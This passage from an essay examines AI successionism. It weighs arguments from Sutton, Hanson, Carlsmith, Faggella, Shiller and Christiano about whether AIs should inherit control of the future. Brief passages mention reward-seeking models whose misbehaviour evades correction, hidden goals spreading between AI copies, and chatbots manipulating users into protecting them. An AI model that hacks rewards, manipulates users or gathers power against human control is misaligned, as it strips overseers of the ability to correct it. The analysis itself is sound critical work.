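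Ordinary bad governments face limits that a singleton would not. A state that ruins its economy falls behind its neighbours, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better places. Assadi quotes a warning from Caplan that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no outside world to compare it with. It could also stagnate safely, because a dictator without rivals can forbid all change instead of having to work out which changes will keep him in power. Hanson has a less dramatic worry, that a world government would slowly decay, as companies and legal systems often do, with no competitor to replace it.

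Trying to create a singleton is risky too. If one country tried to impose one by force, others might go to war to stop it. Assadi also doubts that anyone can achieve much, because if competition shapes history more than decisions do, deliberate attempts to change its course will probably have little effect. Suppose a campaign for world government cut the chance of an evolutionary future from 10% to 9% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. The campaign would be worthwhile only if an evolutionary future were more than twice as bad as the tyranny. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government.

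### Sutton's case against central control

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award, thinks people have become too willing to accept such risks. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's report of a lecture there, quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". His examples include proposals to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power, and he likened these to restrictions on speech and trade (The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*).

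Sutton argues that the authorities would abuse their power or obstruct useful work with bureaucracy. He also argues that fear would divide groups that could have lived together peacefully, and he thinks cooperation is the source of everything good in the world. He applies the same argument to humans and AIs, and the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends decentralised cooperation for both.

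Sutton is right that safety can be an excuse for taking power, and to ask who would hold it. But some of his examples need no central authority. The fishers of Alanya restricted one another's boats without putting anyone in charge, and AI companies could agree on safety tests in the same way if the law allowed it. Decentralised cooperation also needs a way to deal with those who refuse to cooperate. Sutton says people cooperate when their surroundings make it rational, and he wants AIs to live in such a world. Somebody would have to create those surroundings and maintain them against anyone who profited from cheating, which is close to what Bostrom meant by changing which minds succeed.

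### How much competition to limit

Sutton's objection is strongest against broad controls, so much depends on how little control would be enough. In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of control, at least against locust values, because nobody can bargain with minds that aim only to grow and consume.

The narrowest rule would forbid anyone from creating minds with such values. Broader rules would limit space colonisation, population growth, military power or even technical progress. Carlsmith finds all of this frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one of them would overthrow him. A government that suppresses new kinds of mind before they become powerful may destroy something harmless, or something better than itself.

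One member of his audience suggested banning only the locusts' values. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be much easier if locusts were the only threat, but thought someone would first have to check the other ways good values could lose. It may also be hard to say where the ban should start. Another questioner pointed out that the first dangerous minds would probably be only half locust. A company that cares slightly more about growth each year never crosses an obvious line, and a law strict enough to stop it early would also restrict many ordinary businesses.

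A law against creating certain minds would also need to be enforced everywhere someone could build one. That might require the power to monitor a great many computers, which is the kind of power Sutton fears. Carlsmith notes that people may want some of this power for other reasons, such as preventing anyone from creating minds to torture them or from spreading instructions for weapons that could kill everyone. In that case, limiting competition would add less to the danger of tyranny than it first appears, because much of the power needed would already exist.

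Democracies already limit competition selectively, letting businesses compete on price and quality but punishing fraud and violence. Carlsmith accepted this comparison and admitted that his conclusion, that the world needs the right mixture of freedom and control, is a little boring. He also warned that anyone who argues for more control should expect a worse version than they had in mind. The people in charge might use their position mainly to keep newcomers out, as guilds and monopolies do.

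Even a perfect mixture might protect only one civilisation. Bostrom's definition excludes a world government that has independent rivals within reach, and aliens who had never limited their own competition could be such rivals. A civilisation that restrained its growth for the sake of its values might then lose to one that didn't. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that no such aliens are close enough to matter.

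## The case for accepting what competition produces

Controls on competition are worth their drawbacks only if competition would produce something worse without them. Robin Hanson doubts that it would. He expects future minds to have values that many people today would dislike, but thinks we should treat AIs as parents treat children who turn out differently from them. Richard Sutton recommends a similar attitude because he thinks succession is inevitable and that we should be proud of it.

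### Rivals and descendants

Hanson presented his argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), whose title echoes Moravec's. Evolution gave people an instinctive fear of strange, powerful others who live alongside them and might compete with them. Hanson thinks recent progress in AI has triggered this fear, so people talk about future AIs as if they were hostile aliens on their way. But he regards these AIs as humanity's descendants because people will have made them, and evolved creatures tend to support their descendants, even very different ones.

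Hanson compares AI to space settlement. He thinks it would be a mistake to stop people from leaving Earth out of fear that, because space is so large, its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Nobody lives in space yet, so there is no rival group to fear, only future descendants, some of whom will live on Earth and some elsewhere. He sees AIs as descendants too, who will spread into new kinds of mind instead of new places.

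Hanson allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's. They might have a reason to oppose emigration. With AI, this exception could cover many people, because a parent whose children will have to compete with AIs for land, energy and influence is in much the same position as someone whose family can't live in space.

### Whether AIs are descendants

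Some critics said that AIs could be descendants only metaphorically, because they have no human DNA. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, that he meant the word literally. He says that in the general theory of selection, a thing's descendants are the later things that it causes and that resemble it, including in their tendency to cause more such things. Both DNA and culture pass on features, and Hanson thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

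By this definition, even a kicked pebble has descendants if it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, though friction soon stops them. A novelist's descendants include the books of later writers who imitate her. Almost everything people do produces descendants of some kind, so calling something a descendant isn't enough reason to support it.

Hanson therefore adds that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria because they are absorbing nearly everything they can from human culture.

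AIs inherit a lot from us, including our languages, mathematics and jokes. It is less clear that they inherit what led people to write these things down, since an actor can recite a love letter without loving anyone. One reader of Hanson's post objected that AIs "might as well be alien invaders" because they think differently from us and have different brains and bodies.

In Hanson's ranking, the test about harm would also count against AIs that drove human children into poverty or extinction, because they would be harming our other descendants. His criteria support helping the AIs that share most with us and threaten us least, which is different from accepting whichever AIs win.

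A descendant can also be a rival. Henry II of England died in 1189, soon after losing a war to his son Richard. The kin-selection rule *rb > c* also limits how much parents evolve to sacrifice, even for their own children. Hanson would put the relatedness of humans and AIs far above the zero that Hendrycks assigns, because he counts culture as well as genes, but even a very high figure would not justify giving up everything.

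### Why natural selection should guide anyone

Hanson says natural selection "just does not approve" of people favouring their own generation over later ones, a figure of speech meaning that creatures which neglected their descendants left fewer of them. People can accept this as a fact about the past and still want something else, as people who use contraception do.

Another reader argued that people care about their biological children because of instinct and tradition, neither of which leads them to care about AIs. Calling both "descendants" does not make people care about AIs as they do about their children. I think this defeats any attempt to derive a duty to AIs from the theory of selection.

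A more modest version of Hanson's argument still holds. If people fear AIs only because of an instinct about strangers that evolved to deal with rival groups, that fear may be as unreliable as a fear of harmless spiders, which is a good reason to look for better evidence. But Hendrycks's case, for example, rests on claims about competition and reproduction that would need an answer even if nobody were afraid.

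### An argument that may prove too much

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) uses the comparison with descendants against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill us all. By his summary, they reason that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. It would have been very hard to predict, for instance, that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. We therefore can't predict what AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and most of the things they might want would lead them to do so. Happy minds are also rare among possible minds, so the AIs' future would probably contain little of value.

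Hanson thinks this argument proves far too much. Suppose we divide the people of the future into a small group, "us", and a much larger group, "them". Selection and culture will change the larger group, so we can't predict what it will want, and it will be more powerful than the smaller one. By the same reasoning, the larger group will kill the smaller one and take no joy in it. Few people would conclude that we must prevent future generations from changing, so something must be wrong with the argument.

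The comparison shows that unpredictable values do not by themselves imply extinction, but it doesn't show that AIs are as safe as grandchildren, because the amount of unpredictability matters. Our grandchildren will have brains much like ours, so any new culture will have to accommodate familiar feelings such as hunger, affection and boredom. Hanson replies that culture makes humans very pliable. He is right that societies have differed widely, with practices as varied as human sacrifice and monasticism, but nearly all of them have also had music, friendship and care for infants. An AI would have such a common core only if training gave it one.

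Hanson also questions three of the book's claims. He replies that joy may be common among minds, that we may learn something from an AI's training about what it will want, and that people may have a long time to observe AIs and reward good behaviour, so they need not get everything right at the start.

Readers of the review debated the second point. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things, and new products can trigger them. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Both seem right, which suggests that developers might foresee some kinds of mistake but not most of what a mind will come to want. Hanson's third point depends on people noticing bad behaviour while they can still correct it, which would be hard with reward-seeking models like those that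 Højmark and colleagues studied.

### Whether speed matters

Hanson argues in *AI is Acceleration* (2026) that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may simply bring sooner. Descendants have always become more capable than their living ancestors and changed their values against those ancestors' wishes, and have eventually won most conflicts with them. Ancestors still made great sacrifices for their descendants. Hanson says people would need "unprecedented powers" over their descendants to prevent AIs from following the same pattern. In his review he adds that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than how much the minds involved experience.

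One reason is that people alive today could live through many generations of AIs. With the generation lengths that Lo and Zhao assume, an 80-year human life would span 80 to 320 AI generations. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take 2,000 to 8,000 years. An ancient Roman might have hated the modern world but never had to live in it or compete with modern people for food. Someone born today might have to live among distant generations of AIs and compete with them.

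Slow change also gives each generation a chance to raise the next and to undo some of its own mistakes. Grown children usually treat their parents decently even when they could overpower them, partly out of love and partly because they expect to grow old themselves. An AI may have neither reason, so the historical pattern Hanson relies on may not hold between humans and AIs.

The kind of change matters too. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a debate in which Hanson's opponent was willing to start liking different foods but not to lose the wish to eat food that tastes good. Asked for a worrying example, the opponent suggested AIs that only want to make a profit. When Hanson pointed out that people already want profit, the opponent answered that people want it for other things, such as being liked. A change in methods or tastes may leave those deeper aims intact. Some past changes,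 such as those in attitudes to slavery, went further than taste, but none replaced every human aim with the pursuit of profit.

Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, separates gradual change from replacement in another way. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that our values depend on the kind of creature we are, so we have no reason to want abilities that would turn us into something else. He also thought that vastly superior beings would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well. Hughes considers Agar's argument weak against enhancing humans gradually and democratically, but strong against creating completely alien machine minds. If Hanson is right about how much AIs will inherit from us, they will be less alien than Hughes supposes. But replacement would still end every human family, which no previous change in values has done.

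### Carlsmith on fear of the other

Carlsmith replies to Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, an essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). As he reconstructs the argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both differences, so he regards the extra fear as favouritism towards our own group.

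Carlsmith agrees that "othering" can be a vice and that people have often mistaken difference for danger throughout history. But fear of someone different can be justified. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours have good reason to worry, and doing so isn't bigotry. Every ethical view also has to draw lines, for instance to explain why people may own laptops but not slaves.

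The first part of Hanson's denial is that AIs will be more like us than people fear, since companies will design them to fill roles made for humans, and laws will restrain them as laws restrain us. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI can do a human's job without sharing human values, and it is unclear whether laws would still protect humans if AIs held most of the power needed to enforce them.

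Carlsmith is more interested in the second part, Hanson's claim that future humans will be far less like us than we expect, even without AI, because values change mainly through competition, chance and technology rather than careful reflection. Carlsmith points out that if Hanson is right, and our descendants will one day build a world we would find worthless even if we fully understood it, that would be a reason to control the future more. Learning that humans had made that world would be little comfort if we cared about what happened in it.

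Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have their own values. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that nobody had stopped us. A better test is whether the Greeks, after learning and thinking about it, would be glad too. On an optimistic view, Aristotle would eventually agree that slavery is wrong, so preventing abolition would have defeated his own deeper aims. Hanson can't easily rely on this answer, because he denies that reason has done much to change values.

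Carlsmith also rejects the comparison between influencing future minds and brainwashing them. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral rules. That person has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith concedes that real AI training is less innocent, because developers alter a system that already exists.

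In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says that it points to a real discomfort about trying to control the values of everyone who comes later. That discomfort is a good reason to limit how much control people take. Hanson was already describing the problem as a conflict between generations in 2012, according to *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, and he admitted that his opponents' response deserved consideration.

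### Sutton's four steps

Sutton explained his position in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. He argued in four steps:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will go beyond human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

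He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". The inclusion of augmented humans matters, because a world run by people with improved brains would be very different from one run by machines that had replaced them. He later called succession "sort of inevitable", but also described the four steps as "clear and sure to happen". Even if each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be only 66%. At 95% each, it would be 81%, which is high enough to plan for but still leaves a good chance of another outcome.

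The first step is true today. But people who disagree about how to run the world can still agree on a single ban, as countries did on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The second step is less certain than it sounds, because developers can build capable systems without understanding them. This lack of understanding would make succession more dangerous, but no less likely. The third step seems sound, since AIs already outperform people at many difficult tasks.

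The argument depends most on its fourth step. Among humans, this step is often false, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. It fits relations between species better, since humans control the fate of chimpanzees and not the reverse. When Sutton discussed the point with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google in 2023, in a session Rifat reported in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. His claim overlooks the large animals that prehistoric humans hunted to extinction. The more important gap in the fourth step is that the most intelligent things around could be AIs that earn resources for humans, as in Carlsmith's picture of AI workers, in which case succession would not have happened.

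### From replication to design

Sutton also sees AI as a turning point in the history of the universe. He told Patel that dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and that life is now giving rise to designed minds. He calls plants, animals and people replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. A designer who understands a mind can change it in new ways and at a different speed. Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs, perhaps without any replication. The title of a talk he gave the same year, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, comes partly from this idea.

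If he is right, AI would end the Darwinian kind of succession. Design would certainly replace blind variation as the source of new traits, but it wouldn't necessarily end selection, which still operates among the self-designing AIs in Harris's model. Competition would stop deciding the outcome only if somebody controlled which designs survived, and Sutton claims in the first step of his argument that nobody is in a position to do that.

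His own examples also include replication. Earlier in the interview, he imagined an AI that sends out many copies of itself to learn different things and then takes back what they have learned. He warned that this knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that could take over the original mind. Those goals would spread because they were good at spreading, whether or not any designer wanted them.

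Calling current AIs "designed" also overstates how well their makers understand them. Engineers design the training process, but the resulting behaviour can surprise them, as it did with the silent calculators and the reward-seeking models.

### It will happen, so resistance is pointless

Arguments for accepting succession often move from a prediction to advice. The simplest is that nobody should waste effort fighting what nobody can stop. This has some force when rivals are racing, because a country that gives up AI may lose its influence for nothing if another country builds it anyway. In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it.

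Even if some kind of succession were certain, its date, the nature of the successors and the treatment of humans might not be, so trying to influence them could still be worthwhile, as medicine is even though everyone dies. Sutton accepts part of this. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that we should try to make the future good and any change voluntary. He also warned against feeling entitled, and thought people should put more effort into their families and own goals than into deciding how the whole future must go.

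Believing a prediction of this kind can help make it true. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a large AI company who thought a superintelligent AI would permanently disempower humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but he was helping to build the technology and said "we cannot stop at this point". If enough people in his position stopped, the prediction might fail, though one person's resignation might achieve very little.

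Hanson's own essay contains evidence against fatalism. He begins by complaining that societies have held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and other promising technologies. These cases show that people can restrain a technology even when it offers large benefits, though AI may be harder to restrain because the rewards are greater and rivals are watching one another.

### It will happen, so it is good

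Sutton sometimes goes from calling AI inevitable to approving of it. The summary of his February 2026 lecture says that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he used similar words at a conference in Shanghai, and NUS reports that he called the result an "unalloyed good" in Singapore. He was more cautious in his interview with Patel, where he mentioned bad outcomes and said that we can choose whether to feel pride or horror at our successors.

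Being inevitable doesn't make an outcome good. The sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, for example. A better argument would be that each of Sutton's stages produced more of value than the last, since animals can enjoy things and dust can't, and that the next stage might continue the pattern. But there have been very few stages, and Bostrom's first scenario describes a richer and more complex world with nobody in it to enjoy anything.

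Patel raised the same problem by comparing AIs to a new human generation. People would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, he said, even though Nazis were human. Calling AIs our offspring therefore wouldn't settle whether to trust them with power. Part of Sutton's answer was that he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming.

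A more extreme version comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to speed up technological progress. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its founder, writing as Beff Jezos, argues from physics that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. One of the movement's aims is to help this process along. But a physical tendency is not a goal that anyone has to share. As a commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* points out, we should doubt a formula that gives the highest value to a uniform cloud of gas. The same commenter notes that other forms of successionism don't try to maximise any such quantity.

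Many people who want faster progress reject succession or don't rely on it. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* says that humans will always be "the masters of technology". *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends faster AI development by its short-term benefits, such as greater prosperity, because nobody can predict effects billions of years away. Anyone making that argument still has to weigh those benefits against the dangers of moving fast, but doesn't need any claim about what the universe favours.

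### Selection favours it, so it is better

The most interesting inference is from success in competition to quality. Long survival is sometimes good evidence of quality, since a farming method that has fed a village for a thousand years has passed tests that a new theory has not. Competition also produced every creature that has ever enjoyed its life, and a mind that can't survive can't enjoy anything for long. Hanson therefore holds that any successor must be adaptive, a claim that appears in the title of his interview with Faggella (*Robin Hanson*).

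But surviving a test shows only that something is good at passing that test. If greater fitness meant greater worth, Spiegelman and colleagues could have made one RNA molecule more valuable than another by adding a few drops of a chemical to the test tube. The same goes for the silent calculators, since a fine for wrong answers would have favoured different agents.

Fitness is useful evidence of quality when competition rewards what we care about. The village's farming method had to feed people to survive, so we can infer from its survival that it fed them. Among AIs that no longer need people, survival would be much weaker evidence of whether people, or the AIs themselves, had good lives.

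### Why these beliefs spread

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied the theory of selection to successionism itself in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Ideas can spread because they are true or useful, but also because they relieve a conflict between a person's other beliefs. Kulveit thinks AI creates several such conflicts. Someone who builds AI may know the arguments that it is dangerous but still want to see themselves as a good person. People find it sad to think of becoming obsolete and frightening to think of going extinct. They also want to be on the winning side, and after centuries of progress they believe that new technology usually makes life better.

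Successionism can resolve all these conflicts at once. If AIs are humanity's worthy children and their rise is inevitable, the people who build them become heroes on the right side of history. People can form this belief from ideas already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty or the wish to extend moral concern to new groups. Chatbots may also spread it, because those that claim to be conscious can persuade users to protect them.

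Kulveit offers little direct evidence that this is why people hold the belief. If he is right, successionism should become more common as people get closer to AI development, both socially and in time, and a survey could test this. After moving to San Francisco, Teslo found that many people regarded handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. That fits the prediction, but people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to join AI companies.

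Even a complete explanation of why people believe something would not show that it is false. Kulveit says his account sets truth aside, though he considers successionism false and dangerous and argues against it separately. A similar account could explain why people fear AI, since believing the world is in danger can give people a sense of importance and a community. If we rejected every belief that comforts or flatters someone, we would reject many true ones.

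The explanation does affect how much the belief's popularity should count as evidence for it. If successionism were equally likely to become popular among AI developers whether it was true or false, its popularity would not be evidence either way. We would have to judge it by its arguments, and Kulveit warns that defenders often argue for the weak claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, while relying on the stronger claim that the kinds likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good.

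## Successors chosen on purpose

The claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable should be assessed separately, because people could act on it without accepting whatever competition produces. They would need criteria for a good successor, a way to check whether a candidate meets them, someone entitled to decide, and a way to make the decision last. A company's directors do something similar when they appoint a chief executive. They know roughly what the job involves, can interview candidates, have the shareholders' authority to choose, and can dismiss the person if the appointment goes badly. No comparable body has the authority to choose a successor for humanity, and people might be unable to dismiss a successor that controlled the future.

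### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, is probably the best-known advocate of choosing a successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) dates his essay on the subject to 2023 and notes that he opposes human torment and destruction. As Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as an entity that is more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and that "subsequently" has more moral value.

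Faggella thinks humans would probably fade out soon after anyone built artificial general intelligence. He doesn't expect people to have much control over this, but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out". So the choice he has in mind is mostly about which successor to have, rather than whether to have one.

His definition makes moral value follow from ability, which is doubtful. Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules could be more capable than humanity and better at surviving, but have no moral value. Faggella avoids this problem when he gives consciousness a role of its own. In a talk in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences better than any human's, shouldn't we let it?

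Faggella gave the talk at an invitation-only symposium that he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests, who included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy on AI, applauded loudly. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

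The applause came from invited guests, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is, and the guests from AI companies did not necessarily speak for their employers. The conversations over drinks afterwards are more informative because they show how much the guests disagreed. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

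Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides this difference. Many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our species, but they want those posthumans to be transformed humans, such as people whose minds have been uploaded to computers. They reject AIs that would simply replace us. In The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, instead describes AI to Faggella as a kind of living system. People who all want a worthy successor may therefore reject one another's candidates.

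Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reason for people not to give up their place just because another being would score higher on some cosmic scale. But a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life would be valuable to it, so the objection doesn't show that humans may ignore what happens to AIs.

### Shiller's case for replacement

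The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful argument in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity to fall in love and appreciate mathematics. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, painful ageing and desires that nobody could satisfy.

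Shiller adds the principle that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. He defends it by starting with a case of harm. Suppose people today enrich themselves by burning more coal, which leaves the world much worse off in two centuries. Their decision also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be alive in two centuries. None of them would have been better off under another policy, because they would not have existed. Most of us still think the decision was wrong. Shiller infers that it was wrong to choose a future with less well-being over one with more, and that the same reasoning gives us a reason to raise well-being when we can.

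The last step concerns resources. Suppose, for illustration, that the Earth can support either 10 billion humans whose lives are each worth 5 on some scale of well-being, or 40 billion artificial minds whose lives are each worth 8. The artificial population is better in both total well-being (320 billion against 50 billion) and average well-being (8 against 5). Shiller concludes that once such minds are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them.

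He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, people who wanted children could still have them, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or just a good and decent thing to do.

Shiller considers whether we could improve humans instead, but argues that evolution didn't make our bodies easy to fix, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he answers that artificial minds could vary more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

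The most serious objection is that extinction might harm present people more than Shiller assumes. His principle applies only when they would lose little, and he counts mainly their comfort. Many people also want their families, languages and religions to continue, and they would lose all of this even if they lived comfortably until the end. Shiller compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own race or sex. But people can value something without despising its alternatives. Parents don't exchange their child for a happier one, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even if we could replace them with something better.

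Cohen's point applies more clearly to existing people than to people who haven't been born, and Shiller doesn't propose to remove anyone who exists. The point answers Shiller only if it applies to humanity as a whole or to traditions passed between generations. A large enough benefit might also outweigh it.

Shiller assumes that designers could easily leave out bad traits, but in practice AI developers have so far been unable to do this reliably, as the reward-seeking versions of o3 showed. Shiller's argument is about minds that turned out as their makers intended, so it doesn't support handing the world to the AIs that people can actually build.

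### Christiano's second-best plan

Paul Christiano asked in a 2018 post which of those less perfect AIs would be good enough. He was writing about unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that aren't trying to do what people want. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* respond to his post.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. An AI that produced a merely decent future would fail this test.

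Christiano separates the question of whether an AI's welfare matters from the question of whether it would do good things with the universe. A dog's suffering matters, but nobody would put a dog in charge of a country. He worries that people who rightly want to treat conscious AIs well will conclude that they should be happy with whatever those AIs choose to do. Companies may make this worse by building AIs that are very good at winning sympathy.

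People who trust AI often compare it to a child. Christiano thinks a company is just as good a comparison, and asks readers to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect little good from unaligned AIs may be picturing a paperclip maximiser, or another AI with alien or random preferences. AIs that learn from human writing may well turn out less strange. But the PepsiCo example doesn't require alien preferences, since people already build organisations that pursue profit.

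Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of a planet like ours. Suppose every civilisation in the universe faced a 10% risk of destroying itself with AI, and each handed its world to a simulated civilisation instead. They would in effect swap worlds, and all of them would avoid the risk. A selfish civilisation could cheat by keeping its own world and accepting another, so the simulators would hand over control only to civilisations that would have done the same for others.

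He admits that the plan is wildly impractical. A commenter on his post pointed out that predicting how aliens would behave once they had power might be as hard as building an aligned AI. The same difficulty applies to any unaligned successor. To know that an AI would use the universe well, people would have to know what it wanted, and by then they would have solved much of the alignment problem.

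Christiano therefore treats a good unaligned successor as a fallback. He guessed that it might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to build an aligned AI, but thought that more study could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90%. An aligned AI would let people keep thinking and still hand over control later. An early handover to anything else might be permanent, and the people who made it would lose the chance to learn that they were wrong.

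### A choice made one family at a time

Succession by choice might come about through personal attachment rather than a grand decision. In an online debate about successionism in 2026, one commenter imagined a person decades from now who has come to know a particular AI, "Claude 17", as compassionate, intelligent and poetic. This person prefers the AI to any children they might have, and lets it continue as their descendant. The person's reasons are much like those people have for loving one another, and they aren't trying to maximise anything.

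In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that lives like ours continue after we die. His argument doesn't require anyone to give up having human children, but some people might.

Such choices could transfer control quickly. Suppose that in every generation one person in three leaves everything to an AI, and the rest leave everything to their children. If the AIs never die and keep what they inherit, the human share of the world's wealth shrinks by a third each generation, and after three generations AIs own about 70%. These figures are illustrative, and wealth isn't the same as political control, but it would help AIs gain that control.

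Selection might slow the process. People who prefer AIs to children leave no children to copy them, so a taste for human families could become more common, as among the Hutterites. But three generations is a short time for that, and people can pick up the preference for AIs from friends and advertisements.

Each person in this example gets what they chose, but a woman who leaves her house to an AI decides only what happens to that house, and nobody has chosen the combined effect of all these bequests. The decisions would count as a choice by humanity only if people knew roughly where they were leading, had a real chance to stop, and still wanted the result. A law on whether AIs can inherit would give people an occasion to decide. Without one, the outcome could be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, even though it came from affection more than rivalry.

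The person's affection for the AI also needs checking. The commenter's example assumes that nobody has tricked or addicted the person, but the company that sells the AI has a strong incentive to make it lovable. A preference for Claude 17 over a child would be better evidence of the AI's merits if the company gained nothing from that preference.

### Who gets to decide

A few people could also choose on everyone's behalf. In notes on a June 2026 interview, Qureshi reports the view that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may shape decisions for all of civilisation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, describes a new Silicon Valley word for the idea of handing control to AI gently and by choice, and says that more people building AI hold this view than most of us realise. The versions he lists include "President Claude", a "Parliament of Angels" and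 "God". They would need very different safeguards, depending on whether voters could remove the AI from power.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts adopting such an ideology as one way humanity could lose control, even without an AI deceiving or defeating anyone, because people would be giving up the ability to set their own goals.

Expert knowledge can't settle who should choose, because the decision depends on moral judgements. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reduces one of these to a single number. Leaving out its discount for later years, the paper measures welfare as

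W = U + λV

where *U* is the benefit that humans get from what they consume and *V* is the corresponding figure for AIs. If λ is 0, everything that AIs consume for themselves is waste. If λ is 1, it counts as fully as the consumption of a human descendant. Suppose succession would reduce *U* from 100 to 40 and raise *V* from 0 to 200. It would then be an improvement if λ were above 0.3 and a loss if λ were below it. Economists might be able to estimate the other numbers, but they have no special authority to say what λ is.

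A single λ is also too crude for choosing a successor, because it gives the same weight to an AI that enjoys its life and one that feels nothing. People would have to judge each candidate separately.

A worldwide vote would be fairer than a decision by company executives, but it might not be fair enough. If 60% of people voted for succession, more than 3 billion would lose control of their future against their will, and no later election could restore it. Requiring everyone's consent would in practice rule succession out. A compromise would let willing groups hand over only their own territory, provided everyone else had strong enough defences.

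### Why a successor must be able to last

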